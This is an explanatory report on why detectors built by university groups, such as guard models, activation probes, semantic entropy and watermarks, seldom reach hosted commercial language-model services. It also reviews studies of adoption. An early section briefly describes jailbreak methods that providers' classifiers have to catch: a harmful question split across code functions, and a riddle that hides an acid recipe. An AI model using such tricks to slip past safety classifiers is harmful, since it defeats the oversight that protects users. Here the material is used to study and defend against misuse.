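# Why safety research from small university groups rarely reaches commercial AI services

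## From a research prototype to part of a hosted AI service

Both universities and the companies that sell language models do research on making the models safe. Much of the university work produces detectors, which are programs that score a model's input, output or internal state for some property, such as an attempt at misuse, a false statement or machine authorship. A typical small university group consists of a professor and a few students and postdoctoral researchers, and it lacks the computing power and user data of a large company. The group publishes its detector as a paper, often with the code, but few such detectors are ever used in the services through which companies sell their models.

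Commercial AI services usually take the form of a hosted API, an interface through which a customer's software sends text to a model on the provider's machines and receives the model's output. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. The customer never receives the model itself. Some developers instead release open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters. A researcher with the weights can inspect every number the model computes, whereas a customer of a hosted API mostly gets text.

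### One request, from arrival to account review

Suppose a software firm builds a help tool for programmers on a hosted API. A user pastes in the code of a login page and asks why it lets people in without a password. The user may own the page or want to break into it. The tool adds the firm's instructions and sends everything to the provider.

The provider can check this text before the model processes it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes this check in Azure OpenAI, the company's hosted version of OpenAI's models. Classifiers sort each prompt into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) at four levels of severity, and the service returns an error to the customer if the prompt is at a filtered level. Optional classifiers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model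 by risk, and if it suspects a user, it may hold back the answer while it runs further checks.

At this point, a detector has only the prompt and any earlier conversation. Stopping a request here wastes little computation, because the model has not yet written anything, but the prompt may contain little sign of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes attackers who scattered the words of a harmful question across several functions in ordinary-looking code and told the model to reassemble them.

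If the login question passes, the model begins its answer, writing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in successive layers. It uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the provider's software draws one. A detector inside the provider's system can use the activations, and the provider can also change how the token is drawn. The model may also decline the request, in which case the refusal arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists that case separately from errors for input that fails validation and from cases where a classifier stops an answer partway through.

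Many applications stream answers, showing the text while the model is still writing it. A detector on the output must then judge a passage before it is complete. When Anthropic's streaming classifiers find a violation, the stream ends with a "refusal" marker, and the customer's software has to remove or rephrase the offending turn before the conversation can continue. The provider cannot take back what the user has already read. The detector must also work quickly. If Azure's filter fails or does not finish in time, the customer still gets the answer, unfiltered, with a note of the error.

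It also matters whether an output detector receives the prompt along with the answer. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a user poses a riddle about "winter's breath", born of "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and the model replies in the same metaphors. The reply is harmless verse on its own, but combined with the riddle's clues it is a recipe for hydrochloric acid. An output-only classifier receives just the reply, while what the paper calls an exchange classifier receives both and updates its judgement as the reply is generated.

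A provider may keep logs after sending a response. OpenAI stores them for up to 30 days by default, and they may include prompts, responses and the outputs of its classifiers. Approved customers can have their content excluded under Zero Data Retention. A detector that runs on logs doesn't delay the response and can compare many requests. Forty questions from one account about the login pages of forty different firms are more suspicious than a single such question. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives this as the reason for a new system that looks for patterns across related requests without letting staff read them, because the company's existing checks for these customers examined each interaction separately.

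Providers can penalise customers after reviewing their accounts. When its software finds signs of abuse, Microsoft selects a sample of the customer's prompts and answers. Automated systems review the sample first, and authorised employees review it where necessary. OpenAI warns an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, and cuts off its access to GPT-5 if the requests continue, usually after seven days. If the organisation has attached a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI can block only the user responsible. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* also provides for appeals, because legitimate security work is sometimes flagged.

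### Four kinds of detector

**Guard models** are separate language models that classify the inputs or outputs of another model. A developer can train one on labelled examples or instruct an existing model to do the job. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind instructed a Gemini model, giving it each request with the same fixed prompt for classifying it. OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies text according to a policy that the user writes. OpenAI warns that it can be slow and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may do better.

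A guard model needs only text as input, so an outsider can run one. Customers can also add one to their own software, before or after the hosted model. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests using either the company's free moderation service or the customer's own filter. Such a filter covers only that customer's traffic, so a guard model can check every request only if the provider adds it to the service.

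**Activation probes** are small classifiers that work from the activations. In the simplest version, the developer picks one layer of the model and collects the list of activations *x* for each of the *n* tokens in a text. Training produces a matching list of weights *w*, and the score is the average

(*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

where *w*·*x* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. Cunningham and colleagues put a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weights model from Google, at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small guard model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

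An outsider can run a probe only on a model whose weights are public. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), for instance, comes with detectors of this general type for 29 open models. A hosted API does not normally return activations, and a probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on. A university group can therefore offer the provider of a closed model a method for making a probe, but not a finished probe.

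**Methods that compare several sampled answers** are used to detect statements the model has made up. The software draws each token at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model is asked five times what year a bridge opened and answers 1912 each time, there is some reason to trust the date, whereas five different years suggest a guess. The detector groups the answers by meaning and scores how much they vary. An outsider needs only API access to do this, and Azure's API lets a caller request several answers at once. However, five answers cost roughly five times as much to generate as one, and the method can't catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

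**Text watermarks** are statistical patterns in a model's word choices that someone with the right key can detect. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) explains how one scheme, SynthID-Text, works. A secret key and the few preceding tokens together determine which candidates for the next token get a slight preference in the draw. To detect the watermark, one checks whether a text follows those preferences more often than expected by chance.

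A watermark has to be added as the model writes the text. Anyone can do this with an open model, but only the provider can do it with a closed one, and outsiders also depend on the provider for detection. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced watermarks for future Claude models. Anthropic gives selected enterprises access to its detection service and lets others register their interest. Desyatirikov, who had neither the key nor access to the detection service, tried to determine from prompts and responses alone whether a Claude model carried a watermark, but the planned test was inconclusive.

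A provider can combine detectors in a cascade, where a detector that uses little compute screens everything and passes only doubtful items to one that uses more. In the version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the first detector is a probe, and its score has two cut-off points. The system treats a request as harmless if it scores below the lower cut-off and as harmful if it scores above the upper one, and it sends requests that score in between to a guard model.

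### Thresholds and errors

Somebody must choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags an item, before a detector's scores can lead to action. A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful.

If a service receives 10,000 requests and ten are real attempts at misuse, the base rate is 0.1%. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector might flag nine of the ten attempts and 100 of the 9,990 harmless requests. That is one false negative and a false-positive rate of about 1%, but only nine of the 109 flagged requests, or about one in twelve, are real attempts. Raising the threshold to 0.95 might reduce the false positives to ten but increase the number of missed attempts from one to three.

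A test set can hide this completely. With the threshold back at 0.8, the same detector would flag about 450 of 500 attempts and five of 500 harmless requests, so about 99% of its flags would be right. Only the base rate is different, because attempts make up half of this test set.

### Three outcomes for an academic project

In direct adoption, a provider runs the academic group's own code or trained detector. In reimplementation, it builds its own version of the published idea, possibly without using any of the group's software. Otherwise, the provider may use the work only as a test, for example by trying its own detector on the group's data, or only cite it in a paper.

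A single system can use the work of different outside researchers in different ways. Kramár and colleagues trace the linear probe to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, then at the Université de Montréal. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same paper, but they trained their own probes on Anthropic's models with their own training formula, so they reimplemented the method. They also used WildChat, a published collection of conversations between users and a chatbot, as a test during development, adjusting the thresholds of several classifiers until each refused 0.1% of it.

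### The steps and who decides

Five pieces of work lie between an idea for a detector and its routine use in a hosted service.

1. **Build the detector.** The academic group decides what to build, within the limits of its funding and of what reviewers will accept for publication.
2. **Test it on live traffic**, meaning the requests that real users send. The provider decides, because it holds the traffic, and its promises to customers restrict it in turn. Microsoft, for one, undertakes not to use customers' prompts to improve its products without their permission. A common form of test is shadow deployment, in which the detector runs on live traffic and the provider records its verdicts without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5.
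3. **Release it.** The group and its university choose whether to publish the code, the trained weights and the data, and under what licence.
4. **Find a way into the company.** A researcher or engineer at the provider has to take the method up and persuade a team to spend time on it.
5. **Win the product decision.** The managers responsible for the service weigh the detector's benefit against its cost, the delay it adds and the customers it will wrongly refuse. Other engineers then have to install and maintain it. At Google, Kramár and colleagues credit a separate workstream, Gemini Introspection, with adding probes to the production service, and thank fifteen people on it by name.

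A provider's own researchers can take these steps in order, but a university group generally cannot, because it has no live traffic unless a provider shares some. The group has to release its detector based on results from public test sets, then wait for someone at the provider to be interested enough to test it on live traffic.

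## How to tell whether a method was adopted, and how often it happens

A provider can adopt a university group's detector without anyone outside the company noticing. The MIT licence, a common open-source licence, requires a company to include a copyright notice when it distributes copies of the software, so a provider that only runs the software on its own machines doesn't have to give notice. Reimplementation is even harder to spot, because the provider's engineers write their own code. Testing the service from outside may not show whether the provider uses the method either, as Desyatirikov found when looking for a watermark in Claude's answers.

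The best evidence that a method was adopted is a statement from the provider. Outsiders know that Google DeepMind and Anthropic built on academic research into probes because researchers at both companies published papers that cite it. Many developers disclose much less. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines model cards, the documents that developers release alongside a model. Their safety sections often give general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer tested the model. Popular models had no fuller documentation than obscure ones. These were open-weight models, which outsiders can at least inspect themselves.

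Researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence in patents, code repositories and interviews with people in industry. Their studies concern responsible AI, a broad label for research on the ethical and social effects of AI, including fairness, privacy and energy use. Detectors are only a small part of this research.

### Patents

Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, analysed more than 6 million papers and 32 million citations of research papers in US patents. The study was revised in January 2026, but its data end in 2022. They started from 1,771 companies with at least one AI patent and compared their papers with those of 100 leading American universities. Of the 519 companies that had published any AI research, 34.5% had published something on responsible AI. IBM, Google and Microsoft published responsible AI research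 at rates similar to those of elite universities.

Those figures describe what companies study. Ahmed and colleagues looked at patents to learn what companies use, reasoning that a company that builds on a paper will probably cite it when patenting the result. For instance, an IBM patent on detecting unintended bias in chatbots cites a responsible-AI conference paper on ethical problems in dialogue systems. The table shows how many different papers the patents cite. The last column is the first number divided by the second.

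| Papers that patents cite | Responsible AI | Conventional AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| University papers, in patents of all kinds | 396 | 15,236 | 2.6% |
| University papers, in AI patents | 17 | 1,949 | 0.9% |
| Company papers, in patents of all kinds | 88 | 7,532 | 1.2% |
| Company papers, in AI patents | 3 | 1,438 | 0.2% |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that patents cite responsible-AI research at lower rates than conventional AI research. The counts can't establish this on their own, because there is far less responsible-AI research to cite. When comparing publications, they use 2.5% as a reference value for the ratio of responsible-AI papers to conventional ones. If universities publish at about that ratio, 396 responsible-AI papers against 15,236 conventional ones is roughly what one would expect if inventors cited both kinds equally often. The ratio in AI patents is only a third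 as high, but those patents end in 2018, when FAccT, one of the main responsible-AI conferences, began.

The ratios are even lower for papers that companies wrote. Companies publish proportionally less on responsible AI, which may account for much of the difference. But these figures provide no evidence that inventors pass over such research because it comes from a university.

Patents are also a poor guide to what runs inside a hosted API. IBM's citation shows that someone involved in the patent knew of the paper, but not that IBM ran anyone's software. A provider may keep a filter's design secret instead of patenting it, or install free software. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that companies can't patent everything they take from this research, and that some of it reaches practice through open-source tools and internal rules.

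### Code repositories

Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, looked at patents and code repositories, the online folders where programmers store and share software. They selected 1,747 responsible-AI papers from 2015 to 2022 by comparing abstracts with a list of keywords. US patents cited 97 of the papers (5.6%), and 860 (49%) were linked to repositories on GitHub, the largest site of this kind.

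Only the share of papers that reach patents is small, although the study's summary describes those reaching patents or repositories as a small subset. The 40 privacy papers that reached patents made up 7.4% of all the privacy papers but had received almost half of the academic citations in that group.

The 49% overstates adoption. Septiandri and colleagues drew part of their sample from Papers With Code, a website that listed papers with their public code, so papers with repositories were more likely to be included. The typical paper on that site had one repository, which in many cases was probably the authors' own. In the analysis of delays, a paper counted as having reached a repository once a GitHub user had bookmarked or copied the code. A research group could meet that standard by posting code that a single student then bookmarked.

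By this measure, papers took about a year to reach a repository and more than eight years to reach a patent. The patent figure is rough because the papers start in 2015 and the patents end in 2022. The researchers could therefore follow even the oldest papers for only about eight years, and most had not reached a patent by then. Part of the delay is the 24 to 30 months the patent office typically takes to grant an application. If eight years is about right, a detector from 2023 would not appear in patents until around 2031.

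Both studies therefore provide little evidence about hosted language models, which became a mass-market product only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The subject matter is also a poor match for this report. Septiandri and colleagues sorted their papers into fairness, privacy, accountability, explainability and sustainability. Almost two thirds of the papers were about fairness or privacy, and no category was specifically for detecting misuse or false statements.

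### Later publications and interviews

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They searched the titles and abstracts for terms connected with risky uses of deployed systems, such as "misinformation", "clinician" and "hallucinations". About 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers matched.

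These percentages measure what researchers study, and a provider might adopt every method in the 6% or none. The search terms also miss some relevant work, since a paper on detecting jailbreaks might not contain any of them. Only four papers in the collection dealt with how companies moderate and filter text, so a detector could enter a commercial service without any paper reporting it.

Interviews can reveal uses that never appear in a patent or paper. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published up to August 2025. Before 2022, practitioners had seldom heard of the free toolkits for checking a model's fairness or explaining its decisions. In studies since 2023, many reported using such toolkits and adapting them to their own work. Several of the best-known toolkits come from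 Microsoft, IBM and Google, but practitioners also customise LIME and SHAP, two methods of explaining a model's predictions developed at the University of Washington.

Some academic software does reach commercial use, even though more than 120 of the 161 studies in the review report that companies give responsible-AI work low priority. The review covers industry in general, including finance, health care and retail. A bank that uses SHAP to explain its credit decisions runs the model on its own computers and can install whatever software it likes, but it can't add a probe to a hosted language model that it buys access to.

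None of the four studies gives an adoption rate for detectors. To calculate one, a researcher would need a list of published detectors and a record of what each provider did with them. Most of that record would have to come from the providers. Until someone compiles it, the claim that this research rarely reaches commercial services rests on the few cases providers have disclosed, and it is safer for direct adoption than for reimplementation.

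### Two university methods that spread quickly

Some academic methods have reached commercial services within months. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and colleagues at Stanford published in May 2023, is a way of training a model on people's preferences. The training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. Developers had commonly trained a second model to predict these preferences, then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to make the first model produce answers that the second one scored highly. DPO does without the second model. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b*, it adjusts the model to reduce

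−log σ( β · [ log( *p*(*a*|*x*) / *p*₀(*a*|*x*) ) − log( *p*(*b*|*x*) / *p*₀(*b*|*x*) ) ] )

Here *p* is the probability the model currently gives an answer, and *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this training began. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. The quantity falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. An engineer can write the formula in a few lines of code.

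Mistral AI used DPO for a version of its Mixtral model in December 2023, less than seven months after the paper appeared. Meta used it for Llama 3 in April 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI began letting customers use it to train their own versions of its models through its API, and Microsoft has offered it through Azure OpenAI. These count as reimplementations in this reference because the companies needed only the formula.

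vLLM is a case of direct adoption. Woosuk Kwon, Zhuohan Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released this program for running language models in June 2023. A model that is writing an answer keeps the results of earlier calculations in memory so that it needn't repeat them for every new token. Older programs reserved one long stretch of memory for each request, enough for the longest answer it might need, and much of that space stayed empty. vLLM hands out memory in small blocks as the answer grows. In the group's tests, it handled two to four times as many requests as leading alternatives without making users wait longer.

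Companies adopted the vLLM software itself. Amazon described in 2025 how it used vLLM to run Rufus, its shopping assistant, and both Amazon and Google have offered cloud customers ready-made packages for running models with it. The project has belonged to the PyTorch Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source AI software, since May 2025. Many of the project's contributors now work at companies.

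These cases show that providers do read academic papers and act on them, and that software that began in a university can become good enough for commercial use. The fate of detectors must therefore have some other explanation. But Stanford and Berkeley have unusually close ties to the AI industry, so the cases don't show that any small group could do the same.

DPO and vLLM differ from most detectors in at least two ways. They save the provider money or improve its product, whereas a detector adds work and sometimes blocks paying customers. They are also easier to test. An engineer can measure vLLM's speed on the company's own machines in an afternoon, but needs live traffic to find out how often a detector raises false alarms. We can't tell from two successes which difference matters more. DPO is also hard to classify as either product research or safety research, because developers can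 use the same kind of preference data to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

This speed is not normal for academic work outside safety. In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, Raffel (2026) recalls a study from about five years earlier of proposed improvements to the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Most of the improvements gave no benefit when Raffel and other researchers tried them in a different implementation. Two exceptions were mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of the model for each token, and SwiGLU, a change to the calculation within each layer. If most methods of every kind fail to transfer, a low adoption rate for detectors may have nothing to do with safety. Showing that detectors are adopted less often would require comparing them with other methods of similar quality and age.

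Septiandri and colleagues compare responsible-AI research with other fields, but their comparison doesn't work. They report that 16.9% of computer-vision papers and 18.7% of language-processing papers reached a patent or repository, and they describe the rates for responsible AI as lower. But by their own counts, about half of the responsible-AI papers reached one or the other. The responsible-AI rate is lower only if its patent share alone is compared with the combined patent and repository share for the other fields.

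### If ideas count as well as software

One objection to this report's premise is that looking for universities' software undervalues their contribution. Providers' detectors depend on ideas from academic research, including the linear probe, and those ideas may matter more than any program a research group could have supplied.

Among the generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues collected, company papers average 78 citations and university papers 22. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations than any of the six universities. But Strauss and colleagues caution that citations don't measure originality, and that universities often establish the basic concepts that companies then refine. They give neural networks, reinforcement learning and transformers as examples. Transformers are a doubtful example, since the 2017 paper that introduced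 them came mainly from Google.

Ahmed and colleagues found that, in papers from three responsible-AI conferences, companies typically took up a topic after academics had introduced it. Company researchers covered four of ten topics in 2018 and seven by 2022, while academics went from eight to ten. This pattern may be partly due to academics publishing more. They contributed to about 800 of the papers and company researchers to only 160, so academics would probably have reached most topics first even if neither group had influenced the other.

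Universities employ far more AI researchers than the companies' safety teams do, so a small success rate could still add up to a large total contribution. A sceptic can reply that researchers working on other problems seldom solve the one that a safety team faces. Both may be right, because the total can be large even if each piece of research rarely succeeds.

The objection is convincing as far as general ideas go. The absence of university code in a provider's system doesn't show that universities contributed little to it. But counting ideas is also a poor measure, because almost every method can be traced to academic work if one goes back far enough. Alain and Bengio introduced their probes to study what the layers of a neural network represent, not to catch misuse. The influence of their paper is therefore little evidence of whether a provider will adopt a finished misuse detector that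 a university group publishes today. Crediting that group with a reimplementation would require evidence that the provider knew of its work and built something different as a result.

### Whether adoption is the right goal

Raffel objects to the premise on other grounds. Students sometimes come to him discouraged because someone in industry has told them that academic research is irrelevant. He replies that people who say this assume research is useful only if it improves a product or helps a company make money, which is not what his group is trying to do. One of its projects aimed to let scattered communities build powerful models together without depending on a large company. More recently, he has wanted to work on the risks of modern AI, which he says often conflicts with industry's interests.

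He also defends research on small models. Most researchers and practitioners work at a small scale, so a method that helps them is useful whether or not it helps the largest companies. For example, a detector that works on an open 8-billion-parameter model could protect a hospital that runs that model on its own computers, even if no provider installs it.

Raffel's argument is about what research is for, so it isn't evidence of how often providers adopt it. But it does mean that adoption is a fair test of only some projects. A study showing that a commercial filter treats some dialects of English as abusive may succeed by prompting a regulator to act, even if the provider dislikes the study. Adoption is also not a fair test of work whose main purpose is to understand how models behave.

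A detector meant to protect people who use closed commercial models can succeed only if someone runs it on those models.

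## What a university group can build, and what it is rewarded for building

Unlike the provider's own researchers, a university group designing such a detector can't read a closed model's activations, can rarely afford to run models of that size, and has no live traffic. These limits largely determine which methods it can use.

### What hosted APIs return

Apart from text, the most useful output for building a detector is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. A run of low probabilities suggests uncertainty about the facts or the wording. The table shows which hosted models returned these probabilities in late 2026, with an open-weights model for comparison.

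| Model | Text | Token probabilities | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning switched off | No |
| Anthropic: Claude, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | Yes | No | No |
| Google: Gemini 3 series | Yes | No | No |
| Open-weights model on the group's own computers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

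According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a caller can request token probabilities only when reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model works on a problem before answering, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support that value. OpenAI's API reference lists other optional outputs a caller can request, such as the sources behind a web search, but not activations.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface for software written for OpenAI's models. The interface ignores requests for token probabilities. It also returns only one answer per request, so a program that needs ten answers must send the question ten times.

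Google offered token probabilities (logprobs) and then withdrew them. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* announced the feature for business customers in July 2025 with the words "no longer a black box". J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, why newer models didn't return them, and was told that this was intended for the whole 3 series. The reply did not mention Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October 2026.

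Some users learned of the change when their software stopped working. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer whose code used Gemini as a classifier reported that requests that had worked until that day now produced an error. The older Gemini 2.5 models still returned probabilities for J_Kvt, but since September 2026 Google has restricted those models to existing users, so a student starting a project now would have to use something else.

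Providers seldom explain such decisions, but they have reasons to withhold the numbers. Competitors can use them to train rival models, and researchers have used them to recover part of a closed model.

Outsiders are also losing control over how the model writes its answers. In July 2026, Google deprecated temperature, the setting that determines how randomly the model chooses each token. OpenAI tells callers to leave it out unless reasoning is off. Models change quickly too. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, replaced it on 8 October, and now passes any request for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A group that tested a detector on the older model in September can't repeat the test, because the same script now gets answers from the newer model.

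### Computing power and users' requests

The best-known figures on computing power are old. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* reports that industry's models on one image-recognition benchmark were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021. Canada's national computing platform could meet only 20% of academic demand for graphics processors, the chips that run these models.

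A group can invent a detector with few chips. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven open models using a single graphics processor, and the whole experiment took about 0.9 hours. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up 14 of that processor's 48 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes, or at least three such processors, and one with a trillion needs at least 42 processors. A group can compress the parameters to save memory, but it has to show that the compression hasn't affected the detector. Most groups therefore develop their methods on models much smaller than the ones that companies sell.

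A group can partly make up for its lack of live traffic with published conversations such as WildChat. But people who use a research chatbot and agree to have their conversations published may not ask the same things as a bank's customers or someone planning a crime. For work on false statements, researchers more often use quiz questions with known answers, which are easy to score but don't resemble most requests to a commercial service.

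### Semantic entropy: a detector that needs only text

These limits affect, for example, the design of methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a model. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues at the University of Oxford looked for one kind, which they call confabulations. These are wrong answers that change arbitrarily when the same question is repeated. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for instance, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one.

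Semantic entropy is one of the methods that compare several sampled answers, ten in the main experiments. The software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes that judgement. The score is the entropy over the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread among them:

SE(*x*) = −Σ *P*(*c*|*x*) · log *P*(*c*|*x*)

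Here *x* is the question, *P*(*c*|*x*) is the probability that an answer falls into group *c*, and the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times what year a bridge opened. Seven answers say 1912, two say 1921 and one says 1908. Taking each group's share of the answers as its probability and using natural logarithms, the entropy is

−(0.7 · log 0.7 + 0.2 · log 0.2 + 0.1 · log 0.1) ≈ 0.80

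It would be 0 if all ten answers gave the same year and about 2.30 if they gave ten different years. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded sentences that all gave 1912 would also score 2.30, and the detector would raise a false alarm.

The original version of the method computes each group's probability from the token probabilities. When the Oxford researchers ran their experiments, GPT-4's API didn't return those, so they wrote a second version that uses each group's share of the answers, as in the example. It performed about as well on the open models. It also let them test GPT-4 on 150 factual claims from short biographies, although they couldn't run the original version or two of their comparison methods on that model. Because the second version needs only text, it still works with other APIs that later stopped returning token probabilities.

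Farquhar and colleagues compared methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across five sets of questions and six open models, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while three alternatives scored between 0.687 and 0.698. This is a clear improvement, but the wrong answer still gets the better score in about one in five such pairs.

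The method misses errors that the model repeats every time, and it can also flag a harmless difference between answers. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others, the software put the answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

The test conditions also differed from those in many commercial products. Some of the question sets include passages containing the answers, but the researchers withheld them because the models made too few mistakes with them. Companies often give a model search results or a customer's documents to reduce mistakes. Errors in these products may therefore be rarer than in the Oxford tests, and more of them may come from misreading a source than from inventing a fact.

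### What the extra answers cost

Once the model has written the extra answers, the software checks each one against one member of each existing group, in both directions. Ten answers require 18 checks if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the Oxford group OATML, suggests that about five answers are enough and that the whole process takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer.

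In a University of Oxford news item, Yarin Gal, the senior author, called the extra computation "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. The same month, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), including Gal, wrote in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that this computation was holding back practical use. The two statements are compatible, because a hospital that asks a few hundred questions a day can easily generate ten answers to each, whereas a provider that did this for every request would need several times as many chips.

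OATML compared the compute needed for semantic entropy with that needed for a model to write out its reasoning before answering, a step that was optional in 2024. Many current models reason by default, so sampling ten answers also means generating ten rounds of reasoning.

### A cheaper detector that needs activations

Kossen and colleagues tried to avoid the extra computation by training a probe to predict semantic entropy. For each training question, they saved the activations from one answer, then sampled ten more answers to label the question as having high or low entropy. The probe learned to predict the label from the activations, so nobody had to mark the answers as right or wrong. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer, and it can even make a prediction before the model has written anything.

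The probe did better on new kinds of questions than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct, but not as well as sampling. The tests covered only open models, including versions of Llama with up to 70 billion parameters. On a closed model, only the provider could use the probe, which takes less compute than sampling.

A provider can also do something simpler and average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, treating a low average as a warning. In April 2026, Roy and colleagues used 500 trivia questions to compare this measure, called output confidence, with probes trained to predict whether an answer was correct. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

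| Model | Parameters | Probe | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

The probe did better than confidence only on the two smallest models, which answered fewer than 14% of the questions correctly. The paper's abstract gives the largest gap in favour of confidence as 0.157, but the scores for that model, Pythia-6.9B, differ by 0.101. If anything, the comparison favours the probe, because each probe score is the best from five positions in the answer. But some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and the study tested neither probes trained on semantic entropy nor models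 above 7 billion parameters.

Roy and colleagues conclude that the probe's real advantage is that it can flag a question before the model writes its first token, so the provider could run a search first or decline to answer. But the early signal was weak, with scores between 0.60 and 0.66 on the four largest models. They also tried to correct wrong answers by pushing the activations in the direction the probe found. This never produced a right answer on any of the seven models, so a provider using the probe would still need to decide what to do with the questions the probe flags.

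Outsiders can't use output confidence as a cheap detector the way insiders can, because hosted APIs no longer return token probabilities. A group working on GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3 has to use sampling instead, which is the most expensive of the three methods.

### When results from open models carry over

Researchers often use open-weights models as substitutes for closed ones, and how well this works depends on the method. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on open models from three developers, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It uses only the models' answers, so there is some reason to expect similar results on a closed model of the same generation. But most of the evidence comes from models released in 2023, none of which reasoned at length before answering.

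Probes are less portable, because even a retrained probe may need a different layer. Roy and colleagues got the best early signal about 47% of the way through Pythia-1.4B, 25% of the way through Pythia-6.9B and 85% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. The last two are almost the same size but differ in design, training data and later training, and the study doesn't show which of these matters. A company that wants to use a probe has to search for the best layer again on its own model.

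Which method looks best can also depend on model size. Farquhar and colleagues compared their method with several alternatives, including one that shows the model several of its own answers and asks whether the main one is true. This alternative seemed to improve as models grew, and they suggest it might become more competitive on very capable ones. A group that compared the two methods only on small models could therefore recommend the wrong one for larger models.

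Sometimes a method fails to carry over because someone has programmed it differently. Raffel blames "seemingly trivial implementation details" for much of this, including why most published changes to the Transformer didn't help in a new codebase. After an earlier version of the Oxford group's own method appeared at a conference in 2023, OATML found subtle bugs in how the code handled tokens. These bugs had made the published results much worse than they should have been. A provider's engineer who tried that version and got poor results might have dropped the idea for good.

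Raffel recommends testing each new method on many models, in many applications and in several codebases. This would give providers better evidence, but it takes time and computing power and may not lead to another publication for the group.

### What academic work rewards

People often blame academic incentives for the shortage of usable tools with more confidence than the evidence supports. In 2022, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited machine-learning papers and found that the papers most often promoted qualities such as performance, efficiency and novelty, and that few explained how the work met a need in society. But the study covered only successful papers, so it doesn't show whether reviewers would have rejected a careful test of an existing method.

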